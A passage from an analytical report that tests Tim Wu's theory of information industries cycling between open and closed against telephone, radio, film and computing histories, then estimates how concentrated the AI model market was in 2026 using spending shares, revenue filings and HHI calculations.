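FM radio and cable television later added more channels. FM dated from the 1930s but became popular in the United States only in the 1970s, and Wu blames Sarnoff for the delay. The sociologist Paul Starr, reviewing Wu's book in The American Prospect, replies that FM was also slow to spread in countries where Sarnoff had no influence. Australia started FM broadcasts in 1947, shut them down in 1961 for lack of an audience and tried again in 1975. Cable fits the Cycle's account of new technology better than its account of moguls. Decherney and colleagues credit cable's success to Richard Nixon, who wanted to punish the television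 networks, and to Ted Turner, a mogul who opened an industry.

### Film: the cartel that lost and the studios that replaced it

Inventors in the United States and Western Europe developed film cameras and projectors at about the same time. Thomas Edison's company showed short films in peep-show machines to one viewer at a time, while others projected them to an audience. Many small firms then began making films or running nickelodeons, the cheap early cinemas.

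At the end of 1908, Edison's company and other leading equipment makers and film producers agreed to pool their patents. The resulting Motion Picture Patents Company, or Edison Trust, began operating in 1909 and aimed to control the whole American market. It charged high prices and sued those who resisted. It brought 289 legal actions in three years against one of them, Carl Laemmle, later of Universal.

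The Trust could use its patents to harass the independents but not to control what people wanted to watch, and the independents beat it with better films. Trust members saw no reason to make actors famous, since famous actors would want more money. The independents promoted stars and made feature-length films, which suited middle-class audiences used to plays and novels. In 1915 the government, with the independents' support, won a federal antitrust case against the Trust. The Trust had lasted about six years.

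Wu also says the independents fled to Los Angeles as outlaws. Decherney and colleagues point out that film-makers were there before the Trust existed, and that California's sunshine was a good reason to film there until strong studio lights arrived around 1914.

According to Wu, the Trust's defeat made film an open industry for the first time. Any openness was brief. Adolph Zukor, a former cinema owner who had become head of Paramount, had Mary Pickford under contract. A cinema that wanted her next film had to buy Paramount's entire output for the year without seeing it first. Other large studios adopted this practice, called block booking.

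The economists George Stigler and Benjamin Klein defended block booking as an ordinary bulk sale rather than an attempt to exclude competitors, and Wu concedes that they may be right on purely economic grounds. He objects that the leading studios all did it at once, which filled the cinemas' schedules and kept other producers out without any agreement among the studios. Wu calls this "parallel exclusion". American courts have generally refused to treat parallel conduct as collusion. By that standard the studios were an oligopoly but not a cartel, so they do not meet the Cycle's third claim, which requires a monopoly or a cartel.

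Zukor also bought cinemas. In 1926 he acquired Balaban and Katz, a large Midwestern chain, which strengthened his hold on more than a thousand American cinemas. Paramount was now vertically integrated, from the making of films to the screens. The next year the studios fought off the Federal Trade Commission, and Wu regards the industry as closed from then on. (The concentration also made it easier for religious groups to press a common censorship code on the studios.)

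The Justice Department investigated block booking on and off for two decades. The studios won delays during the Depression, when President Roosevelt declared film an essential industry, and again in the Second World War, when they worked for the war effort. In 1948 the government won the Paramount case, and the studios had to give up their cinema chains.

The Paramount decision separated the studios from their cinemas but left the studios in business. Independent companies such as BBS Productions, which made *Easy Rider*, did well in the 1960s and 1970s. Conglomerates then bought studios (Gulf + Western took over Paramount in 1966), and the studios bought successful independents. Wu counts this consolidation as another closing of the industry. But the conglomerates' studios also began to look for films at festivals, and Decherney and colleagues think the public got a wider range of films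 as a result. They also observe that, with some reshuffling, the oligopoly that replaced the Edison Trust was still running Hollywood in 2011, despite the arrival of sound, colour, television, home video and digital cinema.

### Computing and the internet

The computer industry had dominant firms before it had many small ones. Two antitrust disputes helped make room for newcomers. AT&T settled the first with the 1956 consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that opened its patents. The decree also confined AT&T, with some exceptions, to regulated communications, so the company that had invented the transistor could not enter the business of selling computers.

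IBM, the leading computer maker, sold its machines and software as a package. In 1969, under antitrust pressure, it began to sell some software separately, a change called unbundling that let other companies compete to write programs for IBM machines. The Reagan administration later dropped the government's case against IBM, but the software market stayed separate. In the March essay for Brookings, Wheeler argues that decisions like these two gave the internet room to grow. Starr also points to public money, noting that the Defense Department paid for almost all the early development of American electronics and computers after the Second World War, and for the internet.

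The small-computer business was easy to enter by the mid-1970s. Intel would sell its 8080 processor to anybody, and a firm with some knowledge of electronics could build a kit around it. One such firm, MITS, helped create the market with the Altair 8800, which it released in 1975. The basic machine could do very little, so MITS gave it slots for extra parts. Competitors built compatible machines and soon drove MITS out of the market.

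Wu continues the story with Apple, where Steve Wozniak's expandable Apple II gave way to Steve Jobs's sealed Macintosh. Decherney and colleagues consider this account too simple. Tandy and Commodore had market shares comparable to Apple's, and the Commodore 64, whose design was not open, sold more than seventeen million units, more than any other computer model, so buyers evidently did not demand openness. Apple was also less open than Wu suggests, since in 1982 it sued a company that had copied the Apple II.

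IBM's personal computer did more to settle the industry's structure. IBM built it from parts that other manufacturers could also buy, and within a few years the design had displaced nearly all its competitors. But Microsoft owned the operating system and licensed it to every maker of IBM-compatible machines, until IBM no longer mattered much. The same design made the hardware market more competitive and the operating system market less so. A forecast that the whole industry would open or close would have been wrong about one of these markets.

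The internet has a similar division. Its protocols, the common rules computers use to exchange data, are public, and a new service can use them without permission. Standards bodies keep the protocols compatible. The boldest attempt to close this system was the merger of AOL, the largest dial-up internet provider, with Time Warner, which owned cable lines and a large film library. The merger cost Time Warner shareholders about $200 billion.

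Wu thinks AOL failed because people who could find things for themselves on the open internet didn't need its closed service. Decherney and colleagues attribute the failure to broadband. A dial-up provider connected the customer's telephone line to the internet, but a cable or telephone company that sold broadband could make the connection itself at very little extra cost. AOL might have survived as the front page of Time Warner's own broadband service, but the Federal Trade Commission's conditions for the merger prevented that. On either explanation, a company with great scale and ownership of successive layers failed to close the market.

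Concentration came in the services that run on top of the network. Wheeler's list of these includes search, social media and mobile operating systems, where Apple and Google dominate. None of the leading firms had to close the underlying protocols to become dominant. A competitor can still launch a search engine without Google's permission, but then has to persuade people to use it. Phones are less open than the web because the company that controls a phone's operating system can set terms for the programs that run on it.

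### Industries and countries that fit badly

Starr objects more broadly that Wu took the pattern from American industries in one century. The American Prospect cites book publishing as an information industry whose history does not usefully fit the Cycle, but does so in one sentence and without figures. Publishing plausibly differs because a publisher needs no licence for a scarce frequency and no connection to its rivals' customers, and one reader's choice of publisher does not oblige another to make the same choice. Publishers can still merge, so the example shows at most that an information industry can last for centuries without one company closing it off.

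The American Post Office departs from the Cycle from the start, because the government created it as a monopoly. Yet Congress subsidised the delivery of newspapers whatever their politics and extended the service across the country. Starr's point is that access to the Post Office was largely open, since anyone could send a newspaper through it, even though it was closed to competition.

Other countries often went straight to a public monopoly. Germany's postal administration ran the telephones from their start in 1877. Britain had private telephone companies at first, but its Post Office took over nearly the whole system in 1912. Decherney and colleagues note that this example influenced the American takeover of 1918. British broadcasting began in 1922 with a single company, owned by radio manufacturers, which became the publicly owned BBC in 1927. The BBC had no domestic television competitor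 until Parliament allowed commercial television, which started in 1955.

These countries had the same telephones and much the same radio equipment as the United States, so technology alone cannot explain why the American industries moved from open entry to private control. Technology may still have favoured a single telephone network in each town. The United States and Britain both ended up with one, though under different owners.

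### The cases compared

The table below shows whether each case fits the Cycle's claim at the head of each column, and gives the main reason. "Partly" means the claim holds for some layers, firms or years. An asterisk means the writers discussed above dispute the entry.

| Case | Could almost anyone enter at first? | Did a mogul or cartel close it? | Did one firm or cartel control it? | Did an invention reopen it? |
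|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone, from 1894 | Yes, once Bell's patents expired | Partly*: Bell, willing sellers and governments | Yes: one company in each town, usually Bell | Partly: the 1984 breakup, then mobile networks |
| US radio | Yes, though amateurs lost access in 1921 | Partly*: patent pool, federal licences, exclusive contracts | No*: NBC and CBS shared control | Partly*: the 1941 rules, then FM and cable |
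| US film, to 1915 | Yes: small producers and nickelodeons | Yes: the Edison Trust's patent pool | Partly: briefly, and independents survived | No: better films and an antitrust case |
| US film, from 1915 | Partly*: the victors soon closed it | Yes: Zukor and the other studio heads | Partly*: an oligopoly, without proof of collusion | No: the 1948 Paramount decision, for cinemas only |
| Personal computers | Yes: standard parts and kits | Partly*: a shared design with Microsoft's system inside | Partly: the operating system, but not the hardware | Partly: phones and web services drew users away |
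| Internet services | Yes: public protocols | Partly: a few firms in each service | No: different firms lead different services | Not yet |
| Book publishing | Yes | No* | No* | Did not arise |
| US Post Office | No: a monopoly by law | No: the government created it closed | Yes: the state | No |
| British telephones | Yes: private companies | No: the state took over in 1912 | Yes: the Post Office | No: a change of law in the 1980s |
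| British broadcasting | No: one licensed company | No: the government allowed only one | Yes: the BBC | No: a change of law, for television in 1955 |

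## Is there a pattern strong enough to predict from?

None of the American cases fits every stage of the Cycle without qualification, but most ended with a few large firms controlling an important part of the industry. That looser pattern could still support a forecast about AI if something caused it and that cause still exists.

### The case against the Cycle

Starr's main complaint, in The American Prospect, is that Wu never explains what would make industries swing between open and closed. Wu treats the Cycle in some passages as a feature of all human history, like the rise and fall of empires, and in others as a feature of capitalism, citing the economist Joseph Schumpeter on entrepreneurs and "creative destruction". Elsewhere Wu writes of the "exceptionalism" of the information industries. These are different theories. If capitalism drives the Cycle, car and tyre makers should go through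 it too. But if the cause is something peculiar to information, a forecaster has to show that AI shares it. Starr accepts that many industries consolidate as they mature and that inventions or government policies sometimes reopen them, but sees no law in these events because they follow no regular timetable.

Because the American closures all come from one country and one century, they may share a cause that no longer exists. The business historian Alfred Chandler described how large managed firms came to coordinate the industrial economy of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Langlois (2003) observes in *The vanishing hand* that Chandler's history can be read as an account of how business responded to a particular historical episode. The Bell System, the radio networks and the film studios all took shape during those years or soon after. But Microsoft's hold on operating systems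 and Google's on search came much later, so that episode cannot be the whole explanation.

Starr also points out that Wu changes the meaning of "closed". Wu dates the film industry's "second closing" to the fall of the United Artists studio in the early 1980s, but the industry then had nothing like the censorship code of the 1930s, which was a large part of what made the first closing objectionable. If a historian can choose what "closed" means after seeing the outcome, almost any industry can be said to have opened and closed.

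Wu holds that an industry's structure determines how freely people can express themselves through it. Starr objects that Bell's monopoly did not reduce free expression, because common-carrier rules required the company not to discriminate among customers or their messages. If Starr is right, even a correct forecast that AI will consolidate would not be enough to predict how the surviving firms will behave.

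Decherney and colleagues also argue that each episode had its own causes, including moguls, patents, antitrust enforcement and intellectual movements. Some industries skipped a stage. Wu concedes that television never had an open, amateur phase in the United States. He blames Sarnoff and the FCC for holding it back, but in Britain, where neither had any power, people bought only about 20,000 sets before the Second World War. The reviewers add that dominance in technology has changed hands quickly, with IBM and AT&T dominant in the 1980s and AOL a power in the 1990s. They conclude that the Cycle is "just one of many possible cycles", and that the useful task is to find out what determines which path an industry takes.

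### What Wu can say in reply

Wu had answered part of this in Fortune before Starr's review appeared, arguing that digital technology had not eliminated the economic forces that favour large firms, such as network effects and economies of scale. Those forces explain how an industry closes, but not how it reopens. Wu also expected customers to tolerate a dominant firm, even an abusive one, as long as its product was reasonably reliable, and cited Americans' patience with their cable companies as evidence.

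The plentiful venture capital of 2010 reassured Wu less than it did some of his critics. Investors will back a monopolist if that is more profitable than backing a challenger, and earlier challengers had also raised money. The television inventor Charles Francis Jenkins raised millions of dollars from the public in the late 1920s, but his firm soon collapsed under pressure from RCA, its allies and the federal regulator. Wu also granted that Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL had lost ground, and that a dominant position might have become harder to hold. He thought the outcome depended on whether the leading firms could build barriers to keep out competitors.

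The evidence Wu's critics cite gives him a stronger argument than the one he made in Fortune. If a patent pool closed film for a time, exclusive contracts closed network radio, and selective connection helped close the telephone industry, then an industry can close in several independent ways. Blocking one would leave the others, so a forecaster could expect AI to close without knowing which way it will happen.

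This works only if all the routes lead to the same market structure, and in the past they did not. The telephone industry ended with one company in each town. Two companies dominated network radio, a group of studios ran Hollywood, and Microsoft controlled operating systems while computer makers went on competing. The common pattern is that the number of leading firms fell. That is a much weaker claim than the Cycle, but economists have tested it on industries outside communications.

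### Four theories of how industries age

Decherney and colleagues point out that Wu measures openness largely by vertical integration. In 1951, the economist George Stigler proposed that vertical integration starts high in a young industry, falls as the industry grows and rises again as it declines. Firms in a young industry have to make their own materials and equipment because nobody sells them yet. As the market grows, specialist suppliers can make a profit, so they enter and the firms start buying from them. When the industry declines, the suppliers disappear and the firms must again make what they need.

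Wu expects a young industry to do nearly the opposite. Cable television supports Stigler. Cable operators at first paid for channels themselves because there were too few independent programmers, and in 1990 half of all cable channels were vertically integrated, including thirteen of the fifteen most watched. By 2009 only 6% were, including two of the top fifteen. Film supports Wu, because Zukor bought his cinemas while the audience was still growing. The wider evidence is also split. Decherney and colleagues cite four empirical studies in Stigler's favour and three against.

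Besides market size, how well products meet customers' needs could also cause such a pattern. Clayton Christensen, a scholar of business innovation, thought that integrated firms have the advantage while products still fall short of what customers could use, because engineers working on different parts need to talk constantly. He thought that specialists who can deliver faster or build to order do better once products exceed most customers' needs, and that integration returns when firms compete only on price.

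The dominant-design theory of William Abernathy and James Utterback is closer to the Cycle, though it doesn't require a mogul. At first nobody knows what customers want from a new product, and firms offer very different versions of it. Then one design wins general acceptance, as the Model T Ford did among cars. After that, firms compete mainly on price and invest in specialised machinery that pays only at high volume. In *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, Utterback predicts that a few pioneers with wildly fluctuating market shares will give way to many competitors, whose number begins to fall once the dominant design appears. The industry ends as "a classic oligopoly" with stable shares, vulnerable mainly to a product that makes its own obsolete.

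Forecasting depends heavily on recognizing the dominant design when it arrives. Utterback cites George White's view that this is possible because such designs tend to remove a basic technical limit without imposing a new one, make improvements in other parts more valuable, and open new markets. But many designs that later failed could have met those tests in their early years.

Utterback and Fernando Suárez later checked the theory against a range of industries. Most fitted, but integrated circuits did not, and supercomputers were too young to judge, according to AcaWiki's summary of their 1993 article, *Innovation, competition, and industry structure*. In a 1995 follow-up on six industries, *Dominant designs and the survival of firms*, they found that a firm's chances of survival depended partly on how the technology had evolved, not only on the firm's own strategy.

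The economist Steven Klepper explained the same fall in numbers, known as a shakeout, without relying on a dominant design. According to *Systematic Differences and Random Rates*, the core of his explanation is that a firm's size affects how much it invests in better production methods. Suppose a new method costs $100,000 to develop and saves a dollar on every unit. A firm that makes a million units a year saves $1 million in the first year, while one that makes ten thousand saves only $10,000, too little to justify the expense. The large firm's costs fall, prices follow, and later and smaller entrants leave. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if the leader does nothing to exclude rivals.

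Shakeouts are common and can be severe. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compared three theories of shakeouts using the American car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. Early entrants came to dominate, according to AcaWiki's page on the paper, though none of the theories predicted everything that happened. *Industry Life Cycles* (Klepper, 1997), a broader survey, concluded that the standard life cycle describes the formative years of many industries but misses regular patterns that appear once they mature, and that some industries depart from it significantly. The survey provides very little support for Wu on vertical integration. Car makers became more integrated as their industry matured, but the other six industries showed no consistent pattern.

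Even when a shakeout clearly happened, economists can disagree about its cause. The number of American tyre makers rose by more than 80% around 1917, and from 1922 large numbers of them left the industry. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the exits to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916, and to firms' failure to master the new technology. Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* attributes both the entry and the exits to a new submarket for cord tyres. A forecaster in 1915 would have had to watch for different things under each explanation. The timing of a shakeout is also hard to predict. The laser industry kept adding producers for more than thirty years, because lasers for different uses hardly competed with one another, and its shakeout began only in the mid-1990s.

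In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the business strategy economist David Teece examines who profits from an invention, which is a separate question from how many firms survive. To sell a new product, a firm usually needs other things too, such as factories, distribution or a repair service, which Teece calls complementary assets. He argues that if rivals can easily copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are specialised and scarce. For example, the British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner in the United States in 1973 but was not equipped to supply the training and servicing that hospitals needed. General Electric and Technicare already had both, along with experience of selling medical equipment. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and later left the business.

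In Teece's theory, firms have a reason to integrate after a dominant design appears, because those that depend on somebody else's scarce asset will want to own one. The theory also explains how an industry can have many producers while most of the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce asset. But Teece thinks a firm can "rarely" control such an asset completely without a government's cooperation. He also limits the dominant-design theory to mass markets where customers want similar things. In small specialist markets, several designs can survive because a firm loses little by staying small.

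Based on these studies, it is reasonable to expect a new industry with a mass market to lose most of its early entrants and settle into an oligopoly. The studies give no reason to expect a single firm or a cartel, and their findings conflict on whether the survivors will own the layers above and below them.

### How much the choice of cases matters

One way to predict without a theory is to count past cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for this: if something has happened s times in n trials, the estimated chance of it happening in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no trials the estimate is one half, and it moves towards the observed share as trials accumulate.

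If we count telephones, radio, film and personal computer operating systems as industries that closed, the rule gives AI a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, probability of closing. If we add book publishing, personal computer hardware, internet services taken as a whole, and cable channels as industries that did not close, the probability falls to (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 50%.

The estimates also depend on how closure is defined. Wu's end state requires one firm or a cartel, but NBC and CBS were rivals that shared network radio. If radio doesn't count as a closure, the first estimate falls from 83% to 67% and the second from 50% to 40%.

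None of these figures is reliable. There are too few cases, and Laplace's rule wrongly treats them as independent. AT&T held the telephone monopoly, belonged to the radio patent pool, and stayed out of the computer business because of an antitrust settlement. The same courts and Congress dealt with all four industries. If their closures were parts of one American episode, they count as a single case, for which the rule gives 67%. Some of the industries that stayed open may also close later, as the laser industry's late shakeout suggests.

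The worst problem is how the cases were chosen. Wu wrote a book about industries that closed. Starr suspects that Wu saw a struggle between open and closed systems in the present and then found it everywhere in the past. The research on shakeouts has a milder version of this problem. In *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, Klepper describes cars, tyres, penicillin and television as "extreme cases". More examples would not help if they were chosen the same way. If a researcher studied only closed industries and collected a hundred of them, the rule would put AI's chance of closing at 99%.

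### Conditions to look for in AI

These cases were chosen because the industries closed, so they can show how industries close but not how often. Four conditions recur in the histories and the theories, and an observer can check for each in AI without deciding whether the Cycle is real.

High fixed costs have the weakest record as a predictor of consolidation in communications. An early telephone exchange became more expensive per subscriber as it grew, and a new radio network in 1938 could have afforded its studios. A federal court still regarded local telephone service as a natural monopoly in 1987, but the better evidence comes from manufacturing, where large firms could spread the cost of new methods over more units. The effect of a fixed cost depends on its size relative to the revenue that one more competitor could hope to earn, so an expensive product with an enormous market can support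 many firms.

Network effects did more to end telephone competition, because subscribers wanted to reach everyone through one telephone. The strength of network effects depends on whether customers can multi-home, or use several competing suppliers at once. Businesses with two telephones did this, but they hated paying for both.

Nearly every case involved control of a scarce input, but the inputs ranged from patents to film stars, cinemas and contracts with radio stations. Such control keeps rivals out only until they find a substitute, as the Edison Trust's defeat showed.

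The telephone monopoly lasted the longest, and unlike the others it had state support. Regulators kept new telephone companies out, and Congress removed the obstacle to mergers in 1921. The film companies had no comparable protection, and the government won antitrust cases against both the Trust and the studios. One case does not prove that lasting control requires government help, but it is consistent with Teece's view that firms rarely manage a complete lock-up alone.

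| Condition | The condition holds in AI if | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| High fixed costs | The cost of developing a frontier model outgrows the revenue that an additional developer could expect | New developers keep raising the money and reaching the frontier |
| Network effects | A model becomes more useful to each customer because others use the same one, and multi-homing is costly | Customers use several models at once, or switch with little loss |
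| Control of a scarce input | Every developer needs something that a few firms control and nobody can replace within several years, and those firms refuse rivals or charge them more | Independent suppliers compete to sell it, or developers make their own |
| State support | Laws, licences or public contracts keep new developers out, or authorities let the leading developers merge | Authorities block such mergers, or make the leaders share technology, as AT&T had to in 1956 |

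## How concentrated is the AI market at the end of 2026?

Three developers received about 95% of what businesses spent on AI model APIs in 2026. Yet on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among hundreds of models, no developer had even a fifth of the usage. The industry appears well on the way to consolidation when measured by business spending, but fragmented when measured by OpenRouter usage.

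### What businesses spend

The spending shares are estimates from *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

Adding the squares of those shares gives an HHI of 2,770 for 2025 (1,600 + 729 + 441) and 4,067 for 2026 (3,025 + 961 + 81). Both are minimums because they leave out the smaller suppliers, which could add at most 144 points in 2025, if one firm had the whole remaining 12%, and at most 25 in 2026. Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500. By Menlo's figures, the market was above both thresholds in both years, and the rise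 of about 1,300 points is roughly what a merger between two firms with 25% each would cause.

Google's API sales probably grew even though its market share fell sharply. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI, including applications, rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If API spending grew at the same pace, Google's API sales more than doubled.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe Anthropic is winning. Its survey was also fairly small. The polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 decision-makers at American businesses in September 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper report 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

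### Checking Menlo against the accounts

Anthropic had to publish its revenue when it sold shares to the public in late 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports from the filing that the company took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was therefore about 1.7 times OpenAI's, and Menlo's API shares imply a similar ratio of 1.8.

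The two ratios measure different things, since company revenue includes consumer subscriptions. But Pejic says OpenAI prioritised consumers over businesses. If so, Anthropic's lead among businesses alone should be wider than 1.7 to 1, so Menlo's estimate doesn't look inflated in favour of its own investment.

Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is recent. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, compares the companies' run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion and OpenAI's was about $21 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI's had passed $40 billion and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion.

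Run rates are an unreliable basis for comparison. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, which gave $81 billion at the end of October. Four times its third-quarter revenue is only about $68 billion. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be closer to $50 billion than to the widely reported $70 billion, and that the companies calculate the figure differently.

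Another independent source is Ramp, which handles business payments and can see what its customers buy. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Revenue could still be split much less evenly than customers, because 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two developers' revenue in Ramp's data.

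However, Ramp's customers may not be typical. Their spending on Anthropic's models rose only 0.5% in October, while Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% by Ehsan's calculation. Either Anthropic's growth came from other customers, or its run-rate formula magnified a few strong weeks.

### Why the measures disagree

No single measure covers the market, according to *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas, a competition lawyer at Tübingen, considers revenue, downloads, web traffic and tokens, which are the fragments of text that models process and developers bill for. Developers supply models in so many ways that comparable data covering all of them are hard to find.

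Revenue figures leave out free chatbots and downloaded open-weight models. Token counts include free use where it is recorded, but they give a cheap model the same weight as an expensive one. Open models handle 19% of the tokens in Menlo's data but receive 4% of the spending, largely because closed models cost about five times as much per token. Download counts exclude closed models, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks market shares using downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers only the open part of the market. Web traffic data include visits to chatbot sites but not requests between programs, and Menlo reports that software agents now generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

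The HHI can vary by more than a thousand points depending on what is measured. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, calculated an HHI of about 1,150 from tokens on OpenRouter, where the largest supplier had 19%, and about 490 from the number of frontier models each developer released in 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition in AI services, found that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported the main platform that each of 162 businesses used to build agents, and Anthropic was well behind both OpenAI and Google.

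| What is counted | Date | Largest supplier | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | at least 2,770 |
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | at least 4,067 |
| Sales of AI services (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*) | Early 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |
| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | at least 1,770 |
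| Tokens on OpenRouter (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Frontier models released (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 2025 | not given | about 490 |

The low figures at the bottom of the table deserve the least weight. Counting models gives one that nobody buys the same weight as one that earns billions. OpenRouter is useful mainly to people who want to switch among models, while a bank that has settled on one supplier can buy directly from that supplier, so OpenRouter's data probably makes the industry look more fragmented than it is. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls its latest figure "moderately concentrated", which is correct under the 2010 guidelines but not under the 2023 ones.

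It is harder to tell whether concentration is rising or falling. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* shows a fall where Menlo shows a rise, because its data begin when OpenAI had almost the whole market and end before most of Anthropic's surge. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also found rising concentration, even as the number of companies grew, but it counted business relationships among companies from December 2022 to June 2026 rather than sales. Menlo's two annual figures are better evidence for a rise in 2026, though they don't cover the several years of increases that would count as consolidation.

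Thomas concludes that when nobody can measure shares properly, a competition authority should stop treating market definition, market shares and market power as separate steps and examine the effects on competition directly. For example, it might ask whether Anthropic could raise its prices without losing customers.

### Consumers and bundled products

Pejic writes that ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, though its lead is shrinking fast, partly because Google can offer people its own models through its search engine and phones. Anthropic's 55% therefore describes only part of the market. Combining businesses and consumers would make the industry look less concentrated than either part, just as a world index can hide two national monopolies.

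Google's 9% probably understates its business customers. Much of what it sells them comes inside Google Workspace and Google Cloud, as Pejic notes, and doesn't appear as API spending. In Marshall's survey, 24% of businesses named Google's platform as their main one for agents, against 11% for Anthropic's. But the survey asked about the software that coordinates agents, and a company can run Anthropic's models on another company's platform. Google itself now sells an agent that chooses between its own Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude for each job, according to Patience.

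Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns a large stake in Anthropic, as does Amazon. The HHI does not account for these stakes. Counting Google and Anthropic as one firm would raise the 2026 index from 4,067 to 5,057. That would overstate concentration, since a stake does not by itself give control, but the two companies are less independent than listing them separately implies.

### Mergers in 2026

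None of the year's best-known mergers would have joined two leading developers. In September, the Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The deal still needed regulators' approval at that point. Cohere's 2025 revenue was $240 million, about what Anthropic took in every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Even if the two companies held the entire 5% that Menlo attributes to developers outside the top three, their merger would raise the HHI by at most 12.5 points. It would leave one fewer competitor, but the combined company may have a better chance of surviving.

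SpaceX and Tesla will not merge. They announced on 7 December that they had failed to agree on terms (Berkowitz, 2026, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*). The main obstacle was price, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). SpaceX became a frontier developer in February, when it bought xAI, which makes the Grok models. Merging with Tesla, which makes cars and robots, would have been vertical integration and would have left the number of model developers unchanged.

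The 2023 guidelines presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in a highly concentrated market. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic, one of the leaders, would exceed that threshold by buying a supplier with 1% of sales (2 × 55 × 1 = 110).

### New developers

New developers keep arriving, but most offer open models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 in December. The number offering closed models had stayed at ten since April.

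Meta is the most important recent arrival at the frontier. By late October 2026 it had released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Patience ranks alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and followed it three days later with an open-weight model. Meta has the research money and computing power to stay at the frontier, but it lacks a cloud business and a sales force for business customers, and Patience says it earns nothing directly from either model. Meta is therefore a frontier developer but not yet a serious competitor for sales, and the market would fragment only if new entrants were both.

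SpaceX's AI business has instead started by winning customers. Ramp found that 6.3% of its business customers paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, and Kharazian expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic. Pejic, writing less than a month later, expects OpenAI's losses to make it hard for the company to raise money, leaving a race between Anthropic and Google. Both expect only two or three firms to matter, and Anthropic is the only one they both include.

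### How often the lead changes

The lead in AI capability has changed hands more and more often. Demirer and colleagues tracked a composite of test scores from October 2022 to December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year. From around April 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and then Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro led briefly. OpenAI made the next big jump with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. After that, the lead changed more often and the margins were smaller.

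Usage has shifted just as quickly. The most popular model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten models that led in December had only 20% of usage four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, who may switch models more readily than large companies.

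The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found similar movement when it looked at which models offered the best performance for their price, using data up to April 2026. The number of developers with such a model had risen from two to eight in three years, but developers usually stayed in that group for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Much of this turnover is between models from the same company. Demirer and colleagues found that a new version of Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet model mainly took users from the previous version. By Menlo's figures, businesses spent the most on Anthropic's models in both 2025 and 2026, but the models they paid for changed. Rankings of developers change more slowly than rankings of models, but still quickly compared with most industries. OpenAI lost its lead in total revenue within about eight months.

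### Why a concentrated market can have unstable leaders

A high HHI means that a few firms have most of the sales, but those firms and their ranking can change from year to year. If two companies with 60% and 40% of a market swapped shares every January, the index would stay at 5,200.

Such swaps are likely in AI for several reasons. The cost of building a frontier model limits the number of developers, but it doesn't protect any of them from a rival's next release. Many customers already have an account with the rival. In Ramp's data, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, paid both. A few very large buyers can also change the totals by themselves. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites, about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of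 2026, or more than $3 billion, came from two customers.

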